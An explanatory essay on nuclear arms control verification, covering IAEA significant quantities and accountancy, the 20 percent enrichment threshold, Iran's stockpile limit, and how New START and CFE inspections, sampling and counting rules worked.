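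Lyman objects that the accounts could not show in any reasonable time that nobody had stolen this plutonium. He does not claim that anyone did. By the IAEA's planning figure, 206 kg is enough for about 25 bombs.

### What inspectors add

The IAEA therefore supplements annual accounts with other measures. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes those the agency developed at Tokai and Rokkasho.

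One approach is to close the books more often, which is called near-real-time accountancy. If the plant in the example runs for 50 weeks a year, it handles 160 kg of plutonium a week. One percent of this is 1.6 kg, and 3.29 times that is 5.3 kg, less than a significant quantity. But a proper stocktaking takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time for production. The operator instead has to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant is running, which adds new errors. A patient thief could take 1 kg a week and usually stay below the weekly alarm threshold. Adding up the weekly results would only partly help to catch him, because an instrument that reads slightly high one week will probably do the same the next.

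Other measures make it harder to remove plutonium without being seen:

- Sensors follow the level, density and temperature of the liquid in the main tanks, so that inspectors can compare its movements with what the operator has declared.
- Cameras and seals watch over stores and other places where material should not move.
- Inspectors compare the plant with its drawings during construction, looking for pipes that could carry plutonium away unrecorded.
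- A laboratory on the site analyses samples without the delay of sending them to Austria.

Checking the design was a big job at Rokkasho. The plant has hundreds of vessels. The IAEA judged that nearly a hundred mattered for safeguards, and it helped calibrate those. Before the plant started up, inspectors found a flaw in the tank where the operator first measures the dissolved fuel accurately. Air bubbles were collecting under metal sheaths around the measuring tubes and distorting the pressure readings, so the operator had to cut the sheaths away at great expense.

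All this makes a diversion much riskier for the operator, but it does not produce a number to compare with 8 kg. Lyman found no report on Rokkasho's safeguards that claimed the plant would meet the detection goals. He also notes that the system depends on an unusually cooperative operator and government, which share the laboratory with the IAEA. Safeguards matter most in countries where inspectors can't expect such cooperation.

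An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested how well accounting could detect missing plutonium. In 2004 a pipe began to leak, and over several months it spilled dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 significant quantities, into a sealed cell. The plant's safety instruments missed the leak. The accountants noticed it first, in March 2005, when their figures stopped matching. Detection took about eight months, even though nobody was trying to hide the loss and the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational four years earlier.

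### Is 8 kilograms too much?

Critics have mostly objected to the size of the thresholds. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, Cochran and Paine (1995) estimated how much material a bomb needs at different levels of skill, and proposed cutting the thresholds about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium or uranium-233 and 3 kg of uranium-235.

| Explosive yield | Plutonium, low skill | Plutonium, high skill | High-enriched uranium, low skill | High-enriched uranium, high skill |
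|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3 kg | 1 kg | 8 kg | 2.5 kg |
| 20 kilotons (Nagasaki) | 6 kg | 3 kg | 16 kg | 5 kg |

Cochran and Paine's best evidence is a pair of American tests from 1951, one of a bomb with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and the other of a bomb with 5 to 6 kg of high-enriched uranium. Each yielded about a kiloton, which they estimate would cause severe blast damage across some 40 city blocks. They also argue that a threshold should be well below what one bomb requires, because a country could take a little material from each of several plants.

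The US government uses lower figures too. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) gives the Department of Energy's equivalent for plutonium as 4 kg, compared with the IAEA's 8 kg, and attributes the difference to assumptions about the adversary. By 1995 the department required its strictest security for 2 kg of plutonium metal. These figures serve different purposes, because guards have to stop the theft of any useful amount, while IAEA inspectors look for diversion by a government after it has happened. But a country that protects 2 kg as bomb material can't easily argue that amounts below 8 kg don't matter.

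In 1994, the IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, acknowledged that the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, and said that its member states set them. He estimated that lower thresholds could easily double the $68 million the agency was spending on inspections each year. Bruno Pellaud, the head of safeguards, replied that repeated reviews had weighed the physics, the availability of weapons technology and the cost, and had not found enough reason to change the figures. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, so detection does not suddenly become possible at 8 kg. This is true, but in the large plant described above, the chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg is barely higher than the chance of a false alarm.

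Some weapons experts were also cautious about lowering the standard. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, agreed that skilled designers could build a weapon with less material, but he doubted that terrorists could and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". The physicist Richard Garwin wanted the standard set at 4 kg or somewhat less, between the old value and the new proposal.

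According to Moore, the value has not changed since because halving the plutonium threshold to 4 kg would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money. The doubling can only be a rough average, since the effect would vary between facilities. A laboratory with 5 kg of plutonium would move from below the threshold to above it, so the IAEA would watch it much more closely. At a plant like Rokkasho, where annual accounting cannot reliably detect a loss of 200 kg, halving the threshold would not improve the instruments.

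A lower threshold would have more effect on smaller plants. In an example from Cochran and Paine, a fuel factory handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which 15 kg stays behind in its equipment. If the operator can measure this residue to within 10 percent, the uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year. It would approach 8 kg after about five years but pass 1 kg in less than one. With the lower threshold, inspectors would therefore have grounds to demand a shutdown and a clean-out in the first year. Cochran and Paine see this as the purpose of the change. The nuclear industry also recognized this purpose, and a manager at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels accused them of wanting to shut reprocessing down.

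The thresholds also fit some materials better than others, and lowering the numbers would not correct this. Nearly all plutonium has the same significant quantity, although DFAT explains that plutonium from weapons reactors is much easier to turn into a bomb than plutonium from ordinary used fuel. Neptunium and americium may also be usable in weapons, but the IAEA only monitors them and has not given them a significant quantity. A revised list might reasonably be stricter for some materials and more lenient for others.

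### The 20 percent line

The jump from 25 kg to 75 kg at 20 percent enrichment has become more controversial than the 8 kg. A tonne of uranium enriched to 19.9 percent contains 199 kg of uranium-235, or 2.7 significant quantities. A tonne at 20 percent contains 200 kg, or 8 significant quantities. The timeliness goal also drops from a year to a month at 20 percent, although the two materials are almost identical.

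This matters because low-enriched uranium just below the line is much closer to bomb material than its name suggests. Most enrichment work happens in the early stages, when the plant has to remove the most unwanted uranium. DFAT gives figures for a plant that starts with 5,640 kg of natural uranium.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium left | Share of the work for 93% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 703 kg | 64% |
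| 19.9% | 118 kg | 90% |
| 60% | 39 kg | 97% |
| 93% | 25 kg | 100% |

The 118 kg in the second row is less than a third of a significant quantity. After the last tenth of the enrichment work, nearly the same amount of uranium-235 is more than nine-tenths of one.

The IAEA also uses a unit without this jump. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the effective kilogram is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A tonne at 19.9 percent is 39.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 20 percent is 40. A smooth formula like this removes the reason to stay just under a line, but inspectors still need the significant quantity to know how much material is cause for concern.

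For decades the line caused few problems, because ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent. Many small reactors now under development need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). They would use hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes of it, according to *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025).

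In June 2024 Lyman, Garwin and three other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that uranium enriched to more than about 12 percent could make practical bombs. The Union of Concerned Scientists summarized the yields as comparable to those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As early as 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that no quantity of uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could make a weapon, but it had not ruled out uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

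Lyman returned to the subject in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), using a newly declassified 1970s document on the origin of the IAEA's rules. He called for an international review of reactors that need this fuel. The agency's first glossary, published in 1980, already listed 25 and 75 kg, and the agency still bases its inspection goals on these values.

The reactor industry defends the line. The American Nuclear Society's *Open letter to Science* argues that countries set it through the IAEA after weighing the risks at every level of enrichment, and that the United States should not redefine it alone. This is a fair point about procedure, since countries lose a common measure if each sets its own threshold, but it doesn't rebut the claim that the line is in the wrong place.

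Jill Hruby, administrator of the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, replied to the *Science* article in a letter (NNSA, 2025). She wrote that the risk depends on the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel, as well as its enrichment. She was also finalising plans for a study by the National Academies, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

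DFAT had earlier considered having the IAEA either move the line or add a middle category and start high-enriched uranium at a higher level. A middle category would make the jump smaller, and could naturally begin at 10 or 12 percent. But DFAT worried that a more elaborate scheme would make inspections rigid. Every new category would also create another line for fuel designers to stay just below.

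### Iran's 300 kilograms

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers limited Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium for 15 years. Iran could have no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, enriched to at most 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. About two-thirds of the compound's weight is uranium, so the limit was 202.8 kg of uranium. At the maximum enrichment, that much uranium contains 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of a significant quantity. The negotiators set the limit this low, and also limited Iran's centrifuges, so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

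Because the deal set a ceiling, the parties had to settle what counted toward it, a problem that a planning figure largely avoids. The deal left out Russian-made fuel for Russian-supplied reactors, because turning finished fuel back into gas is slow and hard to hide. A joint commission of the parties handled other cases and decided that some enriched uranium in waste was unrecoverable and did not count. The commission kept its early decisions confidential until December 2016, so critics could call them secret exemptions.

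The largest ruling concerned uranium stuck in the pipes of a plant at Esfahan that made uranium powder. Late in 2016 Iran was close to the ceiling. In January 2017 the commission agreed to treat the material in the pipes as unrecoverable, which was the main reason Iran's counted stock fell by about half, to just over 100 kg of uranium. The decision was technically defensible, since some such residue only comes out when workers dismantle a plant. But it also let Iran produce about 100 kg more without breaking the deal.

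Iran exceeded the limit in July 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. The IAEA measured 205 kg of uranium against the permitted 202.8 kg. The excess contained less than 100 grams of uranium-235, far too little to matter for a bomb, but Iran did not dispute that it had passed the limit.

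## Checking a declared count

Iran's breach in 2019 was easy to establish because the IAEA only had to compare a measured weight with the permitted one, without judging how close Iran was to a bomb. Counting rules simplify the inspection of missiles in the same way. An inspector under New START only had to check whether a missile carried the number of reentry vehicles that Russia had declared for it. A government that worries about Russia's nuclear forces would also like to know how strong they are, but that is harder to judge because it depends on the accuracy of the missiles, the power of the warheads, the training of the crews and much else.

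The inspectors' equipment was simple. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, a team could bring measuring tapes, flashlights, magnetic compasses, pocket calculators, seals and neutron detectors. The host country supplied the camera and took the photographs.

### One inspection from start to finish

Inspectors need a declaration to check. Every six months, the United States and Russia exchanged data on the numbers, types and locations of their missiles, launchers and bombers, and they notified each other of changes in between. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, and again when it reached its destination. The Arms Control Association explains that these notices helped American satellites follow the missile.

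Each missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, like a serial number, which its owner applied and could never change. For a missile that travelled in a launch canister, the identifier was on both the first stage and the canister. Once the missile was deployed, the owner repeated the identifier on or near the launcher, where inspectors could read it. Without identifiers, a country could have shown inspectors the same missile at two bases, or used a spare to hide that one was missing.

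An inspection team flew to an agreed point of entry and had up to four hours after landing to name the base it wanted to see. The host then had one hour to freeze activity there. After that, it could not take missiles, bombers or large closed vehicles off the site, open silo doors that were shut, or start adding or removing reentry vehicles. Submarines had to stay in the waters marked on an agreed chart. The journey to the base could take many hours, so without the freeze a crew would have had time to hide something.

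At a missile or submarine base, the escorts gave the inspectors a list showing the number of reentry vehicles on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile to examine. The host had therefore committed itself to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would choose.

If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors first confirmed that they were at the right one. A satellite navigation reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, about 370 metres from north to south. Because the host supplied the receivers, the inspectors could test them beforehand at known locations. At the silo, they watched from within 50 metres as the crew opened it. The escorts also had to show them that no vehicle entering or leaving the area contained reentry vehicles.

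The crew could prepare the missile's front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, out of the inspectors' sight. If it did this in an enclosed space, the inspectors could search the space first and then watch or seal the exits. The crew could also cover each reentry vehicle, but inspectors could measure hard covers in advance, which made it difficult to hide two reentry vehicles under one cover. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the front section from no more than five metres away and count the reentry vehicles.

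To show that a decoy or other object on the front section was not nuclear, the host could use a neutron detector, because nuclear warheads give off neutrons. The escorts took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile and averaged them. If the crew had taken the object off the missile, it passed when its own average reading was no higher than

comparison number = B + 4√B, rounded up

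where B is the average background count. With a background of 100 counts, the object could register up to 140. Random counts of this kind have a standard deviation of about √B, so an object that emitted no neutrons would almost never fail. Under the annex, an object that passed "is, in fact, a non-nuclear object". The negotiators had turned a reading on a counter into an agreed fact.

Inspectors recorded what they found, with photographs of anything ambiguous. They did not rule on whether anyone had broken the treaty, and left disputes to the two governments.

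New START had two types of inspection.

| | Type One | Type Two |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per year | 10 | 8 |
| Places | Bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers | Facilities with only non-deployed missiles, launchers or bombers |
| Main checks | Reentry vehicles on one missile, weapons on bombers, or whether a launcher declared empty is empty | Identifiers and numbers of stored missiles, and whether the owner has eliminated the ones it says it has |

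START had nine types of inspection, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The Congressional Research Service describes New START's verification system as cheaper and less complex than START's.

### What a matching count proves

When the count matched, the inspectors knew one missile carried the declared number of reentry vehicles that day. After many matches, they could be fairly confident that the whole declaration followed the treaty's counting rule. But no number of matches could show that the rule was a good measure of what the force could do.

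Inspectors did not check the power of the warheads, the accuracy of the missile or even whether the warheads were nuclear. An empty bomber at an air base would pass inspection, although it counted as one warhead. A hundred successful inspections would not have shown whether one warhead per bomber was too low a count.

New START's declarations also had no entries for warheads in storage, so inspectors could not check them. In *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024) propose giving each warhead a cryptographic identifier and a "passport" that records its movements. Most checks would use data from the equipment that handles and guards warheads, so inspectors would seldom need to go near one. The team demonstrated an early version in December 2022.

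The former American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller points out in the foreword that the United States would have to allow the same access to its own bases that it demanded at Russian ones. Its air force and navy would reject inspections that slowed their operations too much, and the whole government would object to any that revealed too much about warheads. The proposal would extend the count to weapons that New START left out, but inspectors would still compare items with declared entries.

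### Ten missiles out of several hundred

Each Type One inspection at a missile or submarine base covered one missile, so inspectors saw only a small sample. Suppose a fraction f of a country's missiles carry undeclared warheads, and inspectors choose n missiles at random. Each choice has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest missile, and the cheater escapes only if all n choices do. The chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is therefore

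P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10 percent of the missiles are overloaded, ten inspections have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all ten miss is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent.

| Share of missiles with undeclared warheads | Chance of finding one in 10 inspections | Chance in 50 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% |

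Fifty inspections would take five years, and the last column assumes that the cheating continues at the same level throughout.

The real chances were probably somewhat lower. The ten inspections also had to cover bomber bases, and if two went there, the chance of detecting the 10 percent cheater in a year would fall from 65 to 57 percent. Inspectors could not inspect a submarine at sea until it returned to port, and a cheater might put its extra warheads at a base that inspectors seldom visited. But inspectors did not have to choose bases at random, and satellite pictures or other intelligence might point them to the right one.

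Even the 10 percent chance in the bottom row may be good enough. A country might have 400 deployed missiles, each with room for four extra warheads. Overloading 10 percent of the missiles would add 160 warheads, about a tenth of New START's limit of 1,550. Overloading 1 percent would add only 16, which would hardly change what the country could do in a war. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those four overloaded missiles within a year, inspectors would have to open about 210 of the 400. No military would accept that many inspections, and the other side would gain little from them.

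The chance of detection depends on how many missiles are overloaded, not on how many warheads the cheater adds. If the country put one extra warhead on each of 160 missiles, ten inspections would almost certainly find an overloaded missile. If it put roughly the same number of extra warheads on only 23 missiles, seven on each with room for them, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. A sensible cheater would therefore concentrate its extra warheads on a few missiles, which is easier for a country whose missiles have many empty places.

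Inspections can also deter cheating that they would probably miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists deterrence as one purpose of START's monitoring, along with confirming that forces were within the limits. A government that wanted 16 extra warheads would face a 10 percent risk each year that foreign inspectors would find one of its overloaded missiles. The other side might then leave the treaty and add warheads to its own missiles, and the harm to the cheater would far outweigh the value of 16 extra warheads.

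This argument holds only if both sides already have large arsenals. For a country with no nuclear weapons, a single bomb would make an enormous difference, which is why the IAEA's advisers wanted a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. A sample large enough to check a declaration of 1,550 warheads would be far too small for that.

### Sampling under START and the CFE Treaty

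START relied less on this kind of sampling, because satellites could count most of the launchers and the treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Inspectors still compared the items at a site with its declaration, but a country gained nothing by understating the number of warheads on a particular missile. Under New START, an undeclared second warhead on a Minuteman III would have been a violation, so the count depended much more on honest declarations and on inspectors' chances of exposing false ones.

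The CFE Treaty covered too many vehicles for inspectors to pick them one at a time, so they sampled military units and sites. The treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* uses the term "object of verification" for a brigade, regiment or similar unit that holds equipment limited by the treaty, or for a place such as a storage site or military airfield where such equipment is routinely present. Each country had to accept inspections of a percentage of its objects of verification.

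| Period | Quota | Inspections for a country with 400 objects |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20% | 80 |
| Each of the next three years | 10% | 40 |
| Following 120 days | 20% | 80 |
| Each year after that | 15% | 60 |

The American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, explains why the quota changed. It was high at first so that countries could check each other's initial data. It fell during the three years of reductions because no quota applied to inspections of equipment being destroyed. It then rose so that inspectors could confirm that every country had reached the new limits.

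If four of the 400 objects were falsely declared, 60 random inspections would have a 48 percent chance of including at least one, and ten inspections would have a 10 percent chance. However, CFE inspectors had to count a whole unit's equipment rather than the reentry vehicles on one missile, and a team of up to nine people had 48 hours at a site to do it.

The negotiators limited inspectors' access to what the count required. Inspectors could enter any building where tanks or other relevant equipment were routinely present. Escorts could keep them out of places with only personnel doors up to two metres wide, since a tank would not fit through, and could refuse to open containers with any dimension under two metres. Escorts could also cover sensitive equipment or close off a sensitive place, but then had to declare how many relevant items were there and satisfy the inspectors that there were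 no more.

Some equipment counted toward the limits although inspectors had no guaranteed right to see it. The resolution of the 1991 dispute over Soviet naval infantry settled that naval infantry tanks counted, but naval infantry units were not objects of verification. To check them, another country had to request a challenge inspection, which could cover up to 65 square kilometres outside the declared sites, and the host could refuse. In the treaty's final period, a country obliged to accept 60 inspections a year of declared sites on its territory would have faced at most 13 challenge inspections, each of which counted toward the 60.

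### Scoring verification

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University brought about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students together for two days to work with its data on treaties. One result was an index of how intensively agreements provide for verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables:

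- the number of verification mechanisms
- the depth of inspectors' access
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections are automatic or a party can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the verification covers

They gave the first two variables a weight of 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life each got 1.5, and the remaining two got less.

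| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons that could be extremely dangerous, but it scored low because its parties never agreed on a verification protocol. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly observation aircraft over one another, scored above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union each had the motive and the power to demand strict checks from the other.

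The index is useful for comparing what treaties allow on paper, especially when the differences are large. The gap of 1.85 points between START and New START means very little. The authors chose the weights themselves, and the rankings shift when users change those weights in the online tool. START had more types of inspection, which raises a treaty's score on the first variable, but New START's inspectors could check a separate declared number for each missile. The scores also do not measure how likely inspectors were to catch a violation, or whether they could visit at all. New START's provisions were of little use to American inspectors after Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

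Wan and colleagues think it would be easier for AI agreements to require companies to report on their most advanced models, with further checks when agreed triggers are met, than to give inspectors deep access to AI systems or training data. They may be right, but this is a judgement about AI that does not follow from the scores. New START's high score also suggests that close access need not reveal much. Its inspectors stood within five metres of the other side's nuclear warheads, but the host could keep every warhead covered.

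## Moving items into and out of the count

The declarations that New START's inspectors checked soon went out of date as missiles left factories, submarines went in for overhaul and workers cut up old bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and Russia had exchanged 19,128 notifications about such changes by late November 2019, or about six a day since the treaty took effect. A treaty therefore has to specify exactly when a new item starts to count and when an old one stops.

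### When a weapon starts to count

Under START, a physical event determined when each item began to count. According to the treaty text published by the U.S. State Department, a missile began to count when it first left the factory, a bomber when its airframe first came out of the assembly building, and a submarine's missile launchers when the shipyard launched the submarine. A silo began to count when its builders had finished digging the hole and pouring the concrete, or 12 months after digging began, whichever came first.

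A weapon can enter the count before it works. START treated a silo as containing a missile from the day the silo started to count, and a submarine as carrying a full load of missiles from the day it entered the water. A new American submarine with 24 tubes for Trident II missiles, which START counted at eight warheads each, would have added 192 warheads to the total before any missiles were on board.

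Counting a weapon only when it is ready for use would be hard to verify, because readiness is a matter of degree and the owner knows far more about it than anyone else. A government could say that a silo still needed wiring or that a submarine's crew was still in training, and the other side could not look inside to check. A satellite can, however, show whether a submarine is in the water. Without the 12-month clause, a country could also have kept a hundred silos out of the count by leaving the last of the concrete unpoured, then finished them in a crisis. The drawback of counting early is that each new weapon is temporarily overcounted, to the disadvantage of the country building it.

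Satellites cannot easily detect a missile leaving a factory, so START let each side station monitors permanently at the other's factories for mobile missiles. At the Russian plant in Votkinsk, months could pass without a missile for the American monitors to inspect. New START replaced the monitors with a requirement to give notice before a missile left the factory.

New START kept most of the events that moved items into or out of the count under START, but changed the rule for silos, which counted only once their doors were installed and closed. This rule was weaker because a country could have built silos and delayed installing the doors. The other side would probably have seen the silos, but they would not have counted toward any limit.

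New START also dropped the assumption that every launcher was loaded. When a crew took a missile out for maintenance, both the missile and the launcher became "non-deployed", and the owner had five days to report the change. The empty launcher still counted toward the limit of 800, but not toward the limits on deployed weapons.

This made the deployed count more accurate but less steady. In September 2017 the United States had 660 deployed missiles and bombers, 40 below the limit. The Congressional Research Service suggests that two submarines with 20 tubes each were out of service at the time. The figures were similarly low a year earlier, when part of the force was in the dockyard, and some analysts took them as a sign that President Obama was cutting the force below the treaty's limits.

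### Empty silos that kept counting

Under START it was much harder to take a weapon out of the count than to put one in. To eliminate a silo, the US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) required the owner to move the missile and its support equipment at least a kilometre away, remove or destroy the door, and then either dig the silo out to a depth of at least eight metres or destroy it with explosives to a depth of at least six. Until this was done, the silo counted as if it held a missile. The hole had to stay open for another 90 days so that satellites could see it.

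New START accepted much less destruction.

| Item | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Silo | Dig out to 8 metres or blow up to 6 metres | The same, or fill with rubble and earth or gravel, or use a method the owner develops |
| Launcher truck for a mobile missile | Remove the launching gear, cut up its frame and mountings, and shorten the chassis by at least 0.78 metres | Remove the launching gear, and repaint the truck if it stays in use at a declared site |
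| Submarine launchers | Remove the whole missile section, or cut out the tubes and the hull around them | Remove the hatches, the fairings around them and any gas generators used to eject missiles |
| Bomber | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |

START's rules for removing items from the count were expensive to follow, and a country already within the limits had little reason to use them. The United States had its 50 old Peacekeeper silos and another 50 that it emptied of Minuteman III missiles in 2008. It destroyed none of them, so all 100 still counted as loaded when START expired in December 2009. The American total was already below the limit, so the government would have gained nothing under the treaty by paying for the demolition.

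Bombers and submarines also stayed in the count after losing their nuclear role. The United States had never modified the B-1 bomber as START required, so each one still counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead. Four submarines that had been rebuilt to carry conventional cruise missiles still had their old missile compartments. According to the Congressional Research Service, each counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads apiece. Together they added 768 warheads to the count, although they carried no ballistic missiles.

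These overcounts were somewhat reasonable, because a crew can reload an empty silo much faster than anyone can build a new silo.

New START limited the United States to 800 launchers and bombers, which gave it a reason to eliminate launchers it no longer used. It had 1,124 launchers and bombers in February 2011, so it had to remove 324. Of these, 100 were empty silos, which the air force planned to fill with gravel. Eliminating the silos did not affect any weapon in use, although it did remove places where missiles could have gone.

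The United States agreed to show Russia the changes it made to the B-1s and the four submarines instead of destroying anything. Once the United States had converted every B-1, the whole type would leave the count, and Russia could inspect up to three of the aircraft once a year at one of their two bases. Russia could also inspect the submarines up to six more times over the life of the treaty to check that their tubes still could not launch ballistic missiles.

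### Crushing tanks

The CFE Treaty had to remove tens of thousands of items, so its destruction methods had to be cheap and quick. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists four ways to destroy a tank: cutting, explosives, crushing and a wrecking ball. A crew using the ball had to drop it until the hull cracked in at least three places and the turret in at least one. A crew crushing the tank had to make the hull and turret at least 20 percent narrower. Each tank had to arrive with its hull, turret and gun, so a country could not scrap a hull and keep the turret for another tank.

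Each country could remove aircraft from the count by cutting them into three pieces, crushing them, or using up to 200 of them as target drones. Its own forces had to shoot the drones down, but a drone they missed still came off the count if it then destroyed itself.

Countries could also convert some vehicles into civilian ones, such as bulldozers, cranes or fire engines. The treaty limited these conversions, presumably because a bulldozer built on a T-55 is easier to turn back into a tank than a crushed hull is. For tanks, the limit was 5.7 percent of the number a country was allowed to keep, but never less than 150 or more than 750.

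Any country could propose a new method of destruction, but items destroyed that way left the count only if the Joint Consultative Group approved the method. Under New START, a country could use its own method for silos and for conversions without the other side's approval. That difference caused New START's longest argument about what had left the count.

### The dispute over Trident launchers and B-52s

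To meet New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, the United States removed the nuclear equipment from about 40 B-52H bombers and disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, 56 tubes in all. The earlier START treaty would have required it to cut the tubes out of the hull. New START let it keep disabled and working tubes in the same submarine, provided it showed Russia one of each.

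In September 2017 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. Without the conversions, the total would have been almost 900. On 5 February 2018, the deadline for meeting the limits, Russia's foreign ministry announced that Russia had met them but questioned whether the United States had. It said Russia could not confirm that the conversions had permanently made the tubes unable to launch Trident II missiles and the bombers unable to use nuclear weapons.

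The United States replied that its procedures were sufficient. The treaty's procedural rules favored the United States. If Russia had questions about a new method, the United States had to demonstrate it, but Russia could not reject it or insist on changes. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the United States could use the method before the discussion finished.

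Russia had a better case on the substance. Under the same commentary, a converted launcher must be incapable of launching a missile, and the other side must be able to confirm this. A country that has seen the work and remains unconvinced can fairly say it has not confirmed this. The dispute also had practical stakes, because 56 restored tubes could have held 448 warheads if each missile carried eight.

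The negotiators evidently accepted that some conversions could be reversed and relied on inspectors to notice, since the repeat inspections of the four cruise-missile submarines would otherwise have been pointless. This supports the American reading on whether a conversion had to be permanent, but it also means that Russia would be assured only as long as the inspections continued.

In March 2019 Russia's ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said that Moscow would not discuss extending New START until the United States dealt with the complaint. But in November Russia's deputy foreign minister was offering an extension of five years or less. The two countries agreed on the full five years on 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. They announced no settlement of the dispute, and the converted tubes and bombers stayed out of the American count.

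### Weapons that fit no category

Under New START, a new model of ICBM, submarine-launched missile or heavy bomber was a "new type" and counted automatically because it met an existing definition. A strategic weapon that met none of the definitions was a "new kind".

Avangard, a Russian nuclear weapon that glides to its target at very high speed, was easy to classify. It launches on an ICBM, so the missile and its silo already counted. Russia accepted this and showed Avangard to American inspectors in November 2019.

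Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile launched from land. Both could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, but neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber. Russian officials argued that some of their new weapons should not count because they did not meet the treaty's definitions, and they read the definitions correctly.

Article V was meant to deal with such cases, but it was weak. If one side believed that a new kind of strategic weapon was emerging, it could raise the question in the treaty's joint commission, but the other side did not have to delay deployment while they talked. The United States had wanted some of this freedom for itself. During the negotiations it said it would not treat future long-range weapons without nuclear warheads as new kinds of strategic weapon if they fell outside the existing definitions.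 That exception did not cover Poseidon or Burevestnik, which are nuclear, but Russia also benefited from not having to delay deployment.

By May 2019 American and Russian experts had begun to discuss Russia's new weapons. General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, wanted New START to count them. Anatoly Antonov, Russia's ambassador to Washington, said Russia had no interest in expanding the treaty and would want talks on any new one to cover American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons. Some Americans wanted to extend New START only if it counted the new weapons, while others wanted to extend it first and negotiate afterwards. The extension left Poseidon and Burevestnik uncounted.

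START had relied more on banning weapons in advance. It prohibited long-range ballistic missiles on surface ships, missile launchers on the seabed, nuclear weapons in orbit and ballistic missiles launched from aircraft. Such a ban prevents later disputes, but only about weapons someone has already thought of. START's list did not include underwater drones like Poseidon or nuclear-powered cruise missiles launched from land.

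The wording of a definition can affect whether a weapon counts. New START defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Critics pointed out in 2010 that a railway wagon is not self-propelled, so missiles on trains might not count. The Congressional Research Service thought they would, because the treaty's general definition of an ICBM launcher covered any device used to launch an ICBM. It added that the treaty's joint commission could correct the narrower definition if Russia built such a train.

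### What the joint commissions could change

Each treaty had a commission for questions its drafters had not settled. START had the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START had the Bilateral Consultative Commission, closely modelled on it. Either government could call a meeting and put a question on the agenda. Only if both governments agreed, the commissions could discuss suspected violations, adopt measures to make the treaty work better and decide how it applied to new kinds of weapon.

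New START's commission could also change the Protocol, which contained the treaty's definitions and procedures, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Any other change was an amendment and had to be ratified like the treaty itself. The boundary was not always clear. Correcting the definition of a mobile launcher would probably have been a technical change. Counting Poseidon would have used up some of Russia's allowance, which is hard to describe as technical, although the commission could decide how the treaty applied to new kinds of weapon. In practice, Russia's refusal mattered more than the legal question.

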